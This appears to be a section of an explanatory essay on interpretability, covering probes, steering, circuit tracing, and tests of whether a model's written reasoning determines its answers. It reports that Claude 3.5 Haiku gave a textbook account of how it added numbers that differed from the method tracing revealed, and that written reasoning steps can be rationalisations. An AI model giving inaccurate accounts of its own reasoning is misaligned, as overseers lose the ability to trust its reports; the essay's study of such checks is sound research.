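A fairer experiment would use one type of question throughout. Researchers could train a model on a random half of a set of errands and test whether the probe distinguishes the two halves when the model answers both correctly. They could also compare steering along *v* with steering equally strongly in a random direction. Even if the probe passed, its score might reflect a mixture of recall and computation. Du and colleagues' models computed correct sums before giving memorised totals, and Claude used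 both a shortcut and a two-step route to reach the same answer.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Their tracing had instead shown that it roughly estimated the sum and looked up the last digit. The model had learned to explain sums from text in which people do so, and that training needn't give it any access to its own calculations.

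Reasoning written before an answer is different because the model reads it when producing the rest of the reply, but it still doesn't prove how the model reached the answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes evidence that written steps can be rationalisations that don't determine the final answer. Merullo and colleagues present one reply from their edited model as an improvement in logic because it correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false. But the reply grouped the terms wrongly and then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and these two mistakes happened to lead to the right answer.

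A tester can check whether written reasoning affects the answer by changing it. They could replace a sentence stating that the car has to be at the car wash with one stating that only the driver has to be there, then let the model continue. If the answer is still "drive" in nearly every run, the original sentence probably didn't determine it. The tester needs software that lets them edit the model's reasoning, but doesn't need the weights.

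### Who can run these tests

Most of the other tests require the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on models such as Claude and GPT. Anthropic has released its tracing tools for outsiders to use on open models. Patching also takes a lot of computation, because a researcher may have to rerun the model for each component.

Even full access to a model gives only a partial account of its computation. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for studying a replacement model, in which more interpretable components replace part of the original. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does. They confirmed their main findings by intervening in the original model, but they chose which cases to present.

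Nobody seems to have traced the car wash answer in this way. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answers at different distances, but those probabilities can't show how a model arrived at its answer. GPT-OSS-120B may be the best model to try first, since its weights are public and it preferred "drive" at every distance they tested.
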